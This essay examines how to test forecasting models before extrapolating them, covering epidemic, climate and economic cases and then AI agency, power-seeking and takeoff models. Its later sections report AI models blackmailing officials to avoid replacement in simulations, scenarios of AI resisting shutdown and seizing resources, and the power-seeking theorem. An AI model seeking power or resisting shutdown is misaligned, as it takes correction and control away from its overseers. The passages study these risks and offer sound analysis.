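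*Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) notes that a correction for one quantity also can't be applied to another. For instance, the error in a model's predictions of a machine's output can't be used to correct its predictions of the machine's temperature. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, who often have data on one quantity and need a forecast of another.

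### A weight on a spring

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, avoid this problem by putting the correction inside the model, in the part that causes the error. They demonstrate the method on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a fluid-filled device that slows the motion. The weight is released 4 units from its resting position. They forecast its maximum speed when its mass is 5, and their only data are its positions over eight seconds at masses of 1 and 2.

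Newton's second law says that mass times acceleration equals force, so the model is

m × a = −k × x − c × v

where m is the mass, a its acceleration, x its position and v its velocity. The stiffness of the spring, k, and the strength of the damper, c, are free numbers. Oliver and colleagues generated the data from a slightly different system. Its spring behaves exactly as the model assumes, but the fluid in its damper warms up and thins as it works, so c changes over time. They then asked what a modeller should conclude in three different states of knowledge.

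In the first, the modeller is confident in the equation and only needs to find k and c. Calibration at a mass of 1 gives a k of about 2.95, close to the true 3.0, and a c of about 0.8. The fitted curve passes close to the observed positions, but the measurements are so precise that, if the model were right, some of these positions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The model has failed on its own calibration data, so Oliver and colleagues reject it for the forecast. Its errors are small at a mass of 1, but the modeller cannot tell how large they would be at 5.

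In the second state of knowledge, the modeller suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The modeller can let c vary at random and estimate the size of the variation from the data. Oliver and colleagues still reject the extrapolation, whatever the tests show, because a modeller who doesn't know why c varies can't say whether the variation will be larger or smaller at a mass of 5.

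In the third, the modeller has also noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy to the damper more slowly, so the fluid's temperature, and therefore c, should vary less. If so, the variation estimated at a mass of 1 will make the interval at 5 too wide rather than too narrow. The data from a mass of 2 support this. The model calibrated at 1 fits them well, and recalibrating at 2 lowers the standard deviation of c from 0.041 to 0.023. Oliver and colleagues accept this forecast, and the true maximum speed had a reasonably high probability under the model.

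The second and third modellers have the same equation, random c and data, so they would calculate the same forecast. Someone who judged models only by their record, as Friedman recommended, could not choose between them. But the third modeller also has an explanation of the error that predicts how it changes with mass, and has checked that prediction once. This gives the third modeller only a little more support than the second, because the check covers a step from 1 to 2 and the forecast goes to 5.

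### Two questions before accepting the forecast

Even when a model passes the tests, Oliver and colleagues also ask whether the forecast depends on something the tests were insensitive to. In this case it doesn't. With the values of k and c from the first calibration, the equation gives a maximum speed of about 2.6 at a mass of 5. Raising c by 5 percent lowers that speed by less than 1 percent, because the weight reaches its top speed during the first swing, before the damper has absorbed much energy. The same change in c would alter the amplitude of the swing after 20 seconds by nearly 8 percent, so a modeller forecasting that amplitude would want a much stricter test of the damper.

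They also check whether each empirical part of the model stays within its tested range. A mass of 5 is two and a half times the largest mass tested, but mass enters the model only through Newton's law, which nobody doubts will hold there. The spring's force depends on how far it stretches, which is at most 4 units in every case. The damper's force depends on speed and temperature. According to the equation, the weight's top speed is about 5.0 at a mass of 1, 3.8 at 2 and 2.6 at 5, so the damper never has to move faster than it did in the tests.

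A trusted theory can extend a model to new conditions while the model's less reliable parts stay within the range where people have tested them. For example, engineers can forecast how a new building will respond to a load that no building like it has carried, provided that the strain at each point stays within the range where they have tested the material. Crater, the equation used for the shuttle's tiles, was a single empirical formula with no separate theory to rely on, so a larger piece of foam took the whole model outside its range. Forecasters of AI progress have no equivalent of Newton's law either.

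The method can't detect a mechanism nobody has thought of. Suppose a mass of 5 would bend the frame holding the spring, while masses of 1 and 2 leave it straight. The data would show nothing unusual, and since the model doesn't include the frame, both questions would get a satisfactory answer. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method may also miss an error in the knowledge the modeller takes for granted. They particularly value experiments on the system of interest itself, because these can reveal effects nobody has modelled. The foam shots at real shuttle panels were experiments of this kind, but they took place after the accident.

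### COVID-19 deaths

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters had no trusted theory of how people would behave, and few places had completed a wave on which a forecast could be tested. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts for every American state in late March 2020, and officials cited them at White House briefings. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, describe the early model as a curve fitted to data from other places, without causal knowledge of how the disease spread.

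According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME chose the curve because its team objected that standard epidemic models assumed people mix at random, which produced forecasts of millions of American deaths. But the curve also had restrictive assumptions. IHME's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020) assumed that every state without social distancing would introduce it within a week, and that all states would maintain it throughout the epidemic. A Johns Hopkins review, NCRC's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, warned that the method had limited ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

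*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's forecasts with the deaths later reported in each state. The table shows the one-day-ahead forecasts. IHME used its initial model until 2 April, revised versions for the rest of April, and a major revision in early May.

| Date | States inside the 95% interval | Deaths below it | Deaths above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
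| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, death counts in between 51 and 76 percent of states fell outside intervals that should have missed 5 percent. The assumption about distancing can't explain these misses, because distancing takes weeks to affect deaths and the forecasts looked only one day ahead. Moving the whole curve up or down wouldn't have fixed them either, since most of the misses were too high on 30 March and too low on 31 March.

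Coverage was much better later in April, but IHME had made the intervals far wider, and Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the point forecasts. When IHME narrowed the intervals again in May, coverage fell sharply.

Some of the errors may have been in the data. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that five sources gave different daily deaths for New York State. One of them recorded a negative number for 19 April to correct earlier mistakes. The paper therefore scored each of four models against the source its makers had used. Only 10.2 percent of the forecasts came within 10 percent of the recorded number. IHME's first version made forecasts up to two weeks ahead, and 45.7 percent of their prediction intervals did not contain the recorded number. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory had the best coverage, but its forecasts started on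 16 April, too late for New York's first major decisions.

IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds were worse. Between 25 and 31 March, it published intervals for the number of beds that would be in use in New York on 1 April. None contained the actual number, although they were roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, and the forecasts were far too high. From the third week of April the forecasts were too low, and some fell to zero beds in use by the middle of May. Actual use declined slowly, a pattern the Johns Hopkins review had said the method might not capture.

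*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a later, fairer test, in which thirteen teams submitted weekly forecasts from October to December 2020, as a second wave began. The organisers registered the scoring rules four days before the first forecasts. The intervals were again too narrow overall. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only over shorter periods. At best, these results support forecasts a few weeks ahead.

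### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The CDC published the official measure, the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers tried 50 million search terms, kept the 45 that best matched the official figures from 2003 onwards, and held out the winter of 2007 to 2008 as a test. Their estimates for that winter had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

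The test was fair, but the held-out period was another ordinary flu season, so it did not show how the model would perform in unusual conditions. In the spring of 2009, a pandemic began outside the normal season. Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave, and its engineers revised it later that year. Correlation was also a weak measure of accuracy, because an estimate that is exactly double the true value every week still correlates perfectly with it.

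*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani, 2014) reported that the revised system had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The average absolute error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for a benchmark that used only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. Anyone could have run this comparison from the start, without a theory of why people search for flu.

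Lazer and colleagues called the first version part flu detector and part winter detector. With 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms were bound to fit by coincidence, and the engineers had to remove seasonal ones such as searches about high school basketball. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches, which may have changed how often people searched for flu, whether or not they were ill. If so, the company that ran the model caused a structural break of the kind Lucas described.

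The searches were still useful when Lazer and colleagues combined them with the delayed official figures. The error fell to 0.232, a quarter less than the benchmark's.

### Past projections of global warming

Climate models have a much better record in conditions that modellers had not yet observed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed afterwards. The modellers could not have fitted their models to those later temperatures, and over the same decades carbon dioxide rose well above any earlier level in the period covered by thermometer records.

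Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. But a temperature projection combines an assumption about future emissions and other influences on the climate with a calculation of how much the planet warms in response. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and loses, measured in watts per square metre.

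Suppose a projection gave 0.9 degrees of warming because it assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 watts. If forcing actually rose by 1.0 watt and the planet warmed by 0.6 degrees, the projected warming was 50 percent too high. The whole error came from the assumed forcing, because the model and the planet both warmed by 0.6 degrees per watt. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the projections by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

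The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, which projected about 50% more warming than occurred. Much of the difference arose because methane and ozone-depleting industrial gases increased less than the scenario assumed. An international agreement restricted the ozone-depleting gases shortly afterwards, and no physical model could have been expected to forecast that decision.

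The record is more impressive when compared with a simple extension of the recent trend. Global temperature had changed little between the 1940s and 1970, so a forecaster who extended that trend in 1970 would have missed most of the warming that followed. The modellers expected the trend to change because of the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat. This fits the account by Oliver and colleagues, in which a trusted theory allows a model to be used in new conditions, while empirical parts, such as the treatment of clouds, supply the rest.

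The adjusted score is slightly inflated, because nobody knows past forcing exactly, and the extra uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Both scores also cover only global average temperature, and a model that predicts this well may still forecast regional rainfall poorly. The adjusted score, 14 out of 17, is the better guide for someone who wants to know how much warming a given path of emissions would cause. But a planner in 1988 who needed the actual temperature thirty years later also had to forecast emissions, and for that purpose the record was 10 out of 17.

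## Checking economic and decision-theoretic models before applying them to AI

Researchers could check old climate projections against decades of later temperatures, but they have no such record for AI systems more capable than their users. Anyone who applies an economic model to those systems therefore has to judge it largely by its assumptions. In a dispute, a forecaster can check whether those assumptions already settle the disputed point by asking whether the model could produce the outcome one side expects at any setting. If it could not, its results are not evidence against that side.

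### Tasks without written rules

By 2003 economists had strong evidence that firms with more computers hired more educated workers, but no good explanation for it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed that a computer can replace a worker only in routine tasks, which they defined as tasks that people can specify as explicit rules. They classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, because people do both without being able to state the rules they follow.

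The assumption sits in the equation for the economy's output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An extra unit of computer capital replaces a unit of routine labour. Computers can't do any nonroutine labour, however cheap they become, and buying more of them makes that labour more valuable.

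The model fit data on American jobs from 1960 to 1998 well. Routine work declined from the 1970s, most in the industries that computerised fastest, and the model could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates. But the computers of those decades ran almost entirely on explicit rules, so the data could not show what would happen once computers no longer depended on such rules. Autor and colleagues wrote only that nonroutine tasks were out of reach "at present", and noted that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part.

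Later forecasts were often less careful. Susskind (2017) collected several in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*. In 2004 Levy and Murnane wrote of a bakery truck turning left across oncoming traffic that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate the driver's behaviour. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn described taking orders in restaurants as beyond the capabilities of machines, and in 2015 Autor said the same of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse.

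A limited driverless car appeared in 2005, and an app that identifies birds came out in the year of Autor's remark. The 100,000 ordering tablets that two restaurant chains announced in 2013 are weaker evidence, because a tablet follows explicit rules and replaces part of a waiter's job by having the customer enter the order. Autor and colleagues had already pointed out that a machine need not copy everything a worker does, and gave cash machines as an example.

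Machine learning invalidated the assumption that someone must state the rules for a task before a machine can do it. Engineers instead give a system many examples with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers until its own answers match. One such system learned from 129,450 past cases to recognise skin cancer in photographs about as accurately as dermatologists, without anyone having to state how dermatologists do it.

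Economists have explained the failure in two ways. Autor argued that learning systems infer the unspoken rules that people follow, so tasks that looked nonroutine were more routine than anyone had realised. Susskind replied that a machine can follow rules that no person uses. His example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue shows that a machine's rules need not resemble human thinking, but it does not refute the 2003 assumption, because programmers wrote those rules.

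If Autor is right, a task that people find hard to explain should still be somewhat harder to automate, whereas Susskind's view implies that forecasters can infer little from that difficulty. Susskind would replace the old assumption with the hypothesis that machines take over "routinisable" tasks, those for which some set of rules would work, and he lets the range of such tasks change over time. This hypothesis is hard to refute, but forecasters can't use it until someone can identify such tasks in advance. Autor has since accepted that AI overturns the assumption. He would keep the rest of the framework, though he concedes that it now makes fewer sharp predictions.

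Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that economists keep making the same mistake with newer technology. He mainly criticizes Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models can affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation is profitable for about 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent. If costs fall by 15 percent on these tasks, productivity on them rises by about 18 percent, and the economy gains about 0.8 percent. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of the language models of the time. But the 20 percent describes what those models could do, and the forecast runs to 2034. If the share rose to 60 percent, the same calculation would give 2.4 percent.

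### Agency rents in a gold mine

Someone who delegates a task to an AI system has a problem that economists have studied for decades with human workers. In *principal-agent theory*, a principal hires an agent who has different interests and whose conduct the principal can't fully observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine owner who sees what a worker finds but not how hard he digs. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500. Digging hard costs the worker the equivalent of $10 in effort and raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds.

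With a fixed wage, the worker shirks. With a bonus for a large find, hard work raises his chance of getting it by a third, so the bonus must be at least $30 to cover $10 of effort. (Rauba and colleagues use a bonus of $100, which is more than is needed if the worker cares only about money and effort.) With a $30 bonus, the owner pays an average of $20 for work that costs the worker $10. The extra $10 is an *agency rent*, which the worker earns because the owner can't watch him dig.

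In general, the rent is

c × q / (p − q)

where c is the cost of effort, p is the chance of a large find with effort, and q is the chance without it. The table keeps c at $10 and p at two thirds, and changes only q.

| Chance of a large find without effort | Smallest bonus that works | Rent | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 | $0 | $1,490 |
| 33% | $30 | $10 | $1,480 |
| 50% | $60 | $30 | $1,460 |
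| 60% | $150 | $90 | $1,400 |
| 62% | None worth paying | $0 | $1,430 |

The rent rises ninefold between the second row and the fourth, then disappears because the owner does better by letting the worker shirk. It also disappears if the worker can pay a fine. With a $20 bonus for a large find and a $10 penalty for a small one, the worker is just willing to dig and earns no rent.

Conflicting interests between a principal and an agent do not by themselves produce a loss. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) quotes a textbook by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort on this point. If the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, whatever the agent wants. That conclusion assumes an enforceable contract that covers everything the agent might do.

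### Hanson's argument against Christiano

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could go badly wrong without a sudden takeover. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing the number of complaints about the police. In his scenario, society comes to rely on such measures even as they become worse indicators of what people want. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. Some systems also begin to seek influence, and they may eventually seize resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

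The economist Robin Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about agency. He expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work done, so people who get twice as much from their agents would also lose about twice as much. He read Christiano's argument as requiring losses to grow so much faster that people became worse off than before, and he knew of no agency research that supported this. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson described as infinitely smart, yet the rents in them are modest. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old hiring people to manage a fortune or a kingdom would do worse by choosing more capable people.

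In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with a list of monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study settings where institutions punish serious betrayal, and that nobody can count on institutions to restrain powerful AI systems. A reader objected that the list proves little without rates. If clever agents are especially dangerous to weak principals, child rulers should lose their thrones more often than adult ones, and Armstrong's list doesn't show whether they do.

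Hanson's point about infinitely smart agents is also weaker than it looks, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter. However smart the worker in the gold mine is, he can only dig or shirk. Intelligence in such a model means choosing the best action from a short list, whereas the fear about AI is that a smarter system would find actions that nobody had listed.

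### What the agency models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson checked whether agency models are relevant to AI risk, with help from Christiano, Hanson and several economists. They concluded that the existing models provide little evidence about it either way.

Christiano told them he did not expect unusually high rents. In his scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents and use the accumulated influence later, outside the job. Similarly, an employee might spend his pay on a gun and shoot his employer. The employer's loss would be enormous, but the employee's rent would be the same as if he had spent the money on a holiday. Hanson's evidence of modest rents therefore does not contradict Christiano's scenario.

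Carlier and Davidson also considered the older worry, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI system will do something catastrophic that its designers did not foresee. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In nearly all agency models, by contrast, the principal knows every action open to the agent.

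In the gold mine example, suppose the worker can also use explosives, which bring up the large find for certain and cost him only $2 in effort, but flood the mine and cost the owner $1 million. Under the $30 bonus he gains $28 by blasting and $10 by digging, so he blasts. An owner who had never thought of explosives would have offered this same contract. Without explosives in the model, no wage, probability or cost of effort could have made the owner lose the mine. With them, the model gives a loss of about $1 million, but only because the modeler assumed that figure. Neither version provides evidence about whether workers have explosives.

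Economists have written a few models with unaware principals. In one, the employer doesn't know that the agent can improve short-term results in ways that harm the firm's future, and the agent does so. Carlier and Davidson learned little from this model because its result follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that economists find the supply and demand model useful even though its conclusions also follow quite directly from its assumptions.

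Models with a principal less capable than the agent are also rare. Carlier and Davidson found only two, although they asked several specialists in contract theory. They did not explain how they searched, so they may have missed some, but a review of the field also found few. Economists more often study the reverse case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. A principal can't avoid the problem simply by restricting what a capable agent may do. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that the agent needs some freedom to use its greater abilities, and that this freedom makes misalignment harmful.

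Most agency models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable for AI systems about as capable as people, and expected people to stop using systems they could not hold to a contract. A reader replied that this expectation assumes people would notice the problem and act on it, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Another reader suggested that the "contract" with an AI system is its design, meaning the goals its makers give it. No court has to enforce this contract, but someone still has to write it correctly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) develops this comparison. A complete contract would specify the right behaviour in every possible situation. Employers can't write one, and neither can the designers of a *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training.

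Finally, the results depend heavily on details, as they do in the table of rents. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents will inevitably extract some rents. After a reader pointed to a standard model with conflicting interests, imperfect monitoring and no rent, they changed the claim to say that AI agents could extract some.

### Who has to argue for the difference

Hanson objected that he had put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, and had never claimed the agency literature was strong evidence against Christiano. He also complained that thousands of critics dismiss economic theory because its conclusions depend on unproven assumptions, an objection he said applies to any theory. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees can do, so if models without unawareness missed much of what goes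 wrong in practice, economists would have had good reason to build models that include it. He concluded that people who worry about AI should either build such models or say that AI involves unawareness of a very different kind or scale.

Carlier and Davidson replied that they did not think economic theory was useless. They hoped new agency models would show how large the rents of AI systems might be, since more complex tasks tend to raise rents and competition between easily copied systems could lower them. They accepted that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary employment, and counted this against the scenario. But they thought a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to such unawareness.

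Hanson is right that a list of false assumptions would discredit any model, and Friedman defended the theory of the firm on similar grounds. Some of the assumptions Carlier and Davidson question are harmless. Agency models have agents who work for wages, for instance, but Carlier and Davidson thought a modeller could substitute computing time without changing much. The assumption that principals know every action available to the agent matters more, because the two sides disagree about whether AI systems will find catastrophic actions that nobody foresaw. Long experience with human agents is a reason to expect modest losses from AI systems that resemble them. How closely AI systems resemble human agents is a question about AI, which economists can't answer by building more agency models of the existing kind.

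### Evidence from AI agents

Rauba and colleagues argue that the framework fits language models now that they work as agents. It applies when an agent has private information and goals that conflict with its supervisor's. An AI agent has private information because it handles documents and intermediate results that its supervisor never sees, and because nobody can reliably read its reasoning from its internal numbers. As evidence of conflicting goals, the paper cites simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

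They also translate the vocabulary of AI safety into economic terms. A system that secretly works against its user is a case of *moral hazard*, or hidden action. One that behaves well until it has gained more freedom is a case of *adverse selection*, in which the agent hides what type it is. They answer the objection that real agents are not perfectly rational by arguing that developers explicitly train AI systems to optimise, so the assumption may suit AI systems better than it suits people.

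This is a good reason to describe the problem with the framework, but it doesn't show that the modest rents found in models of human agents apply to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds the theory useful for analysing the problem but warns that the usual remedies may not work on AI agents. The blackmail also resembles the explosives in the gold mine, since someone who delegates office work to a language model is unlikely to have planned for it.

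In a comment on Hanson's essay, Steve Phelps described a 2023 experiment that compared agency theory directly with the behavior of language models. He and Rebecca Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and agents based on both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Agency theory relies on the agent responding to what the principal can see, so the newer model seems to have fitted the theory less well.

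*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that language models can behave like textbook economic agents, and that their training data includes economics textbooks. Good results on textbook problems are therefore weak evidence of how the models will behave on unfamiliar ones.

Newer theory has begun to relax the assumption that both sides understand the situation. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the agent is wrong about how its actions change the world, and the principal gradually learns what the agent's mistake is. But the principal knows from the start how those actions actually change the world. To address the fear about unforeseen actions, a model would have to make the principal the mistaken one.

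### A theorem about shutting down

The systems in Christiano's scenario might seek influence because, according to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal. Critics replied that the fear of power-hungry machines comes from attributing human instincts to them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the point by proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

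They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choice over time. In each state, the agent chooses an action that determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutting down is optimal in the 6 where shutdown has the highest reward, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

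The theorem generalises this count. It applies when the final states available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus others. Any reward function can be turned into a set of versions by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. The action with more final states is optimal in at least as many of these versions as the action with fewer. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. With 99 alternatives to shutdown and no tied rewards, staying on is optimal in 99 percent of the versions.

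They also define a measure of power:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, and the state where the agent can choose A, B or C has a POWER of 3/4, which is the expected value of the highest of three such numbers.

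The proof is not anthropomorphic, because it does not assume that the agent has a survival instinct. The model also allows for an agent that shuts down willingly, so it does not rule out either outcome in advance. The outcome depends on the reward function, which the forecaster has to supply.

### From the theorem to trained systems

Counting versions of a reward function does not give the probability that an actual AI system will have one of them. Designers who want a machine to accept shutdown will look among the 6 versions and ignore the 18. They may fail, and the theorem gives some idea of how many ways they could, but their chance of success depends on how training works. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on which rewards go into the average. For example, if the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

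The proof also covers only optimal policies, whereas training produces a policy that did well enough on the examples used. Turner and colleagues left learned policies to later work. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later papers extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. Turner has become more doubtful about the link with training. In a 2022 essay, he argued that rewards shape a system's habits of thought during training and that the resulting system need not aim at reward.

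Seeking POWER is also not always optimal within the model. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a small example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, going north is optimal only a third of the time. Turner presents this as an example of how seeking power can be a detour.

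Philosophers have questioned whether agents will do something just because it is useful to them. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents whose desires are random. He found that rationality would make them more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires or leave more choices open later. He did not find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for expecting a catastrophe was weak at best.

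Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In Turner's model, a reward function can include such scruples. The theorem includes those reward functions among the versions it counts, but it does not show how often training will produce them.

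Thorstad thinks language models already understand human morality well enough to make the extreme cases unlikely. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a system says it would do may not match what it does. The models that blackmailed officials in simulations did so even though companies had trained them, too, to give good moral answers. But blackmail in a simulation is much less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the third claim needs its own argument.

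Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, gives more support to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, though to different degrees. But neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks every pair of options, so the thesis often doesn't predict which of two actions an agent will take. He expects it to predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A forecaster who relies on that result has to show separately that an AI system will get such a chance, because in these models, as in the gold mine, the modeller decides what the agent can do.

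## Checking growth models before forecasting AI takeoff

*AI takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from doing research about as well as people to doing it far better. Governments might have years to adapt to a slow takeoff but only months for a fast one. No takeoff has happened, so forecasters rely on models. Many of these come from the economics of innovation. Unlike the models of agency and power-seeking, they contain numbers that forecasters can estimate from past data.

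In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use one such model to ask how quickly AI progress could accelerate once AI systems do all AI research. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their central calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

### Jones's equation and the feedback loop

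The calculation uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

For AI, A is the quality of the software, E is effective research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. The exponent λ sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving A by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, that percentage falls as the easier ideas run out.

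Jones built the equation to describe economies in which people do the research. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a fixed population in this model can't sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

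growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Now suppose that AI supplies all the research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, better software makes the growth rate rise, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, or r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

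When labour and software have both grown at steady rates, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of labour. For example, if labour doubles every year and quality doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

The population curve that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 solves the same equation, with 1.01 in place of λ − β. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, just as we approach the date von Foerster and colleagues gave for infinite population.

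### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01, and a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

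The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to 9 and add up the time they take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ − β, with the first doubling held at 4.5 months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Months until the pace is tenfold |
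|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.76 | About 370 times | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 100,000 times | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 10 billion times | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | Never tenfold | Never |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | Never tenfold | Never |

When λ − β is 0, software still doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than a sixfold improvement each year. At −0.2, ten doublings take about 91 months instead of 45, and by the end progress has slowed to a quarter of its original pace.

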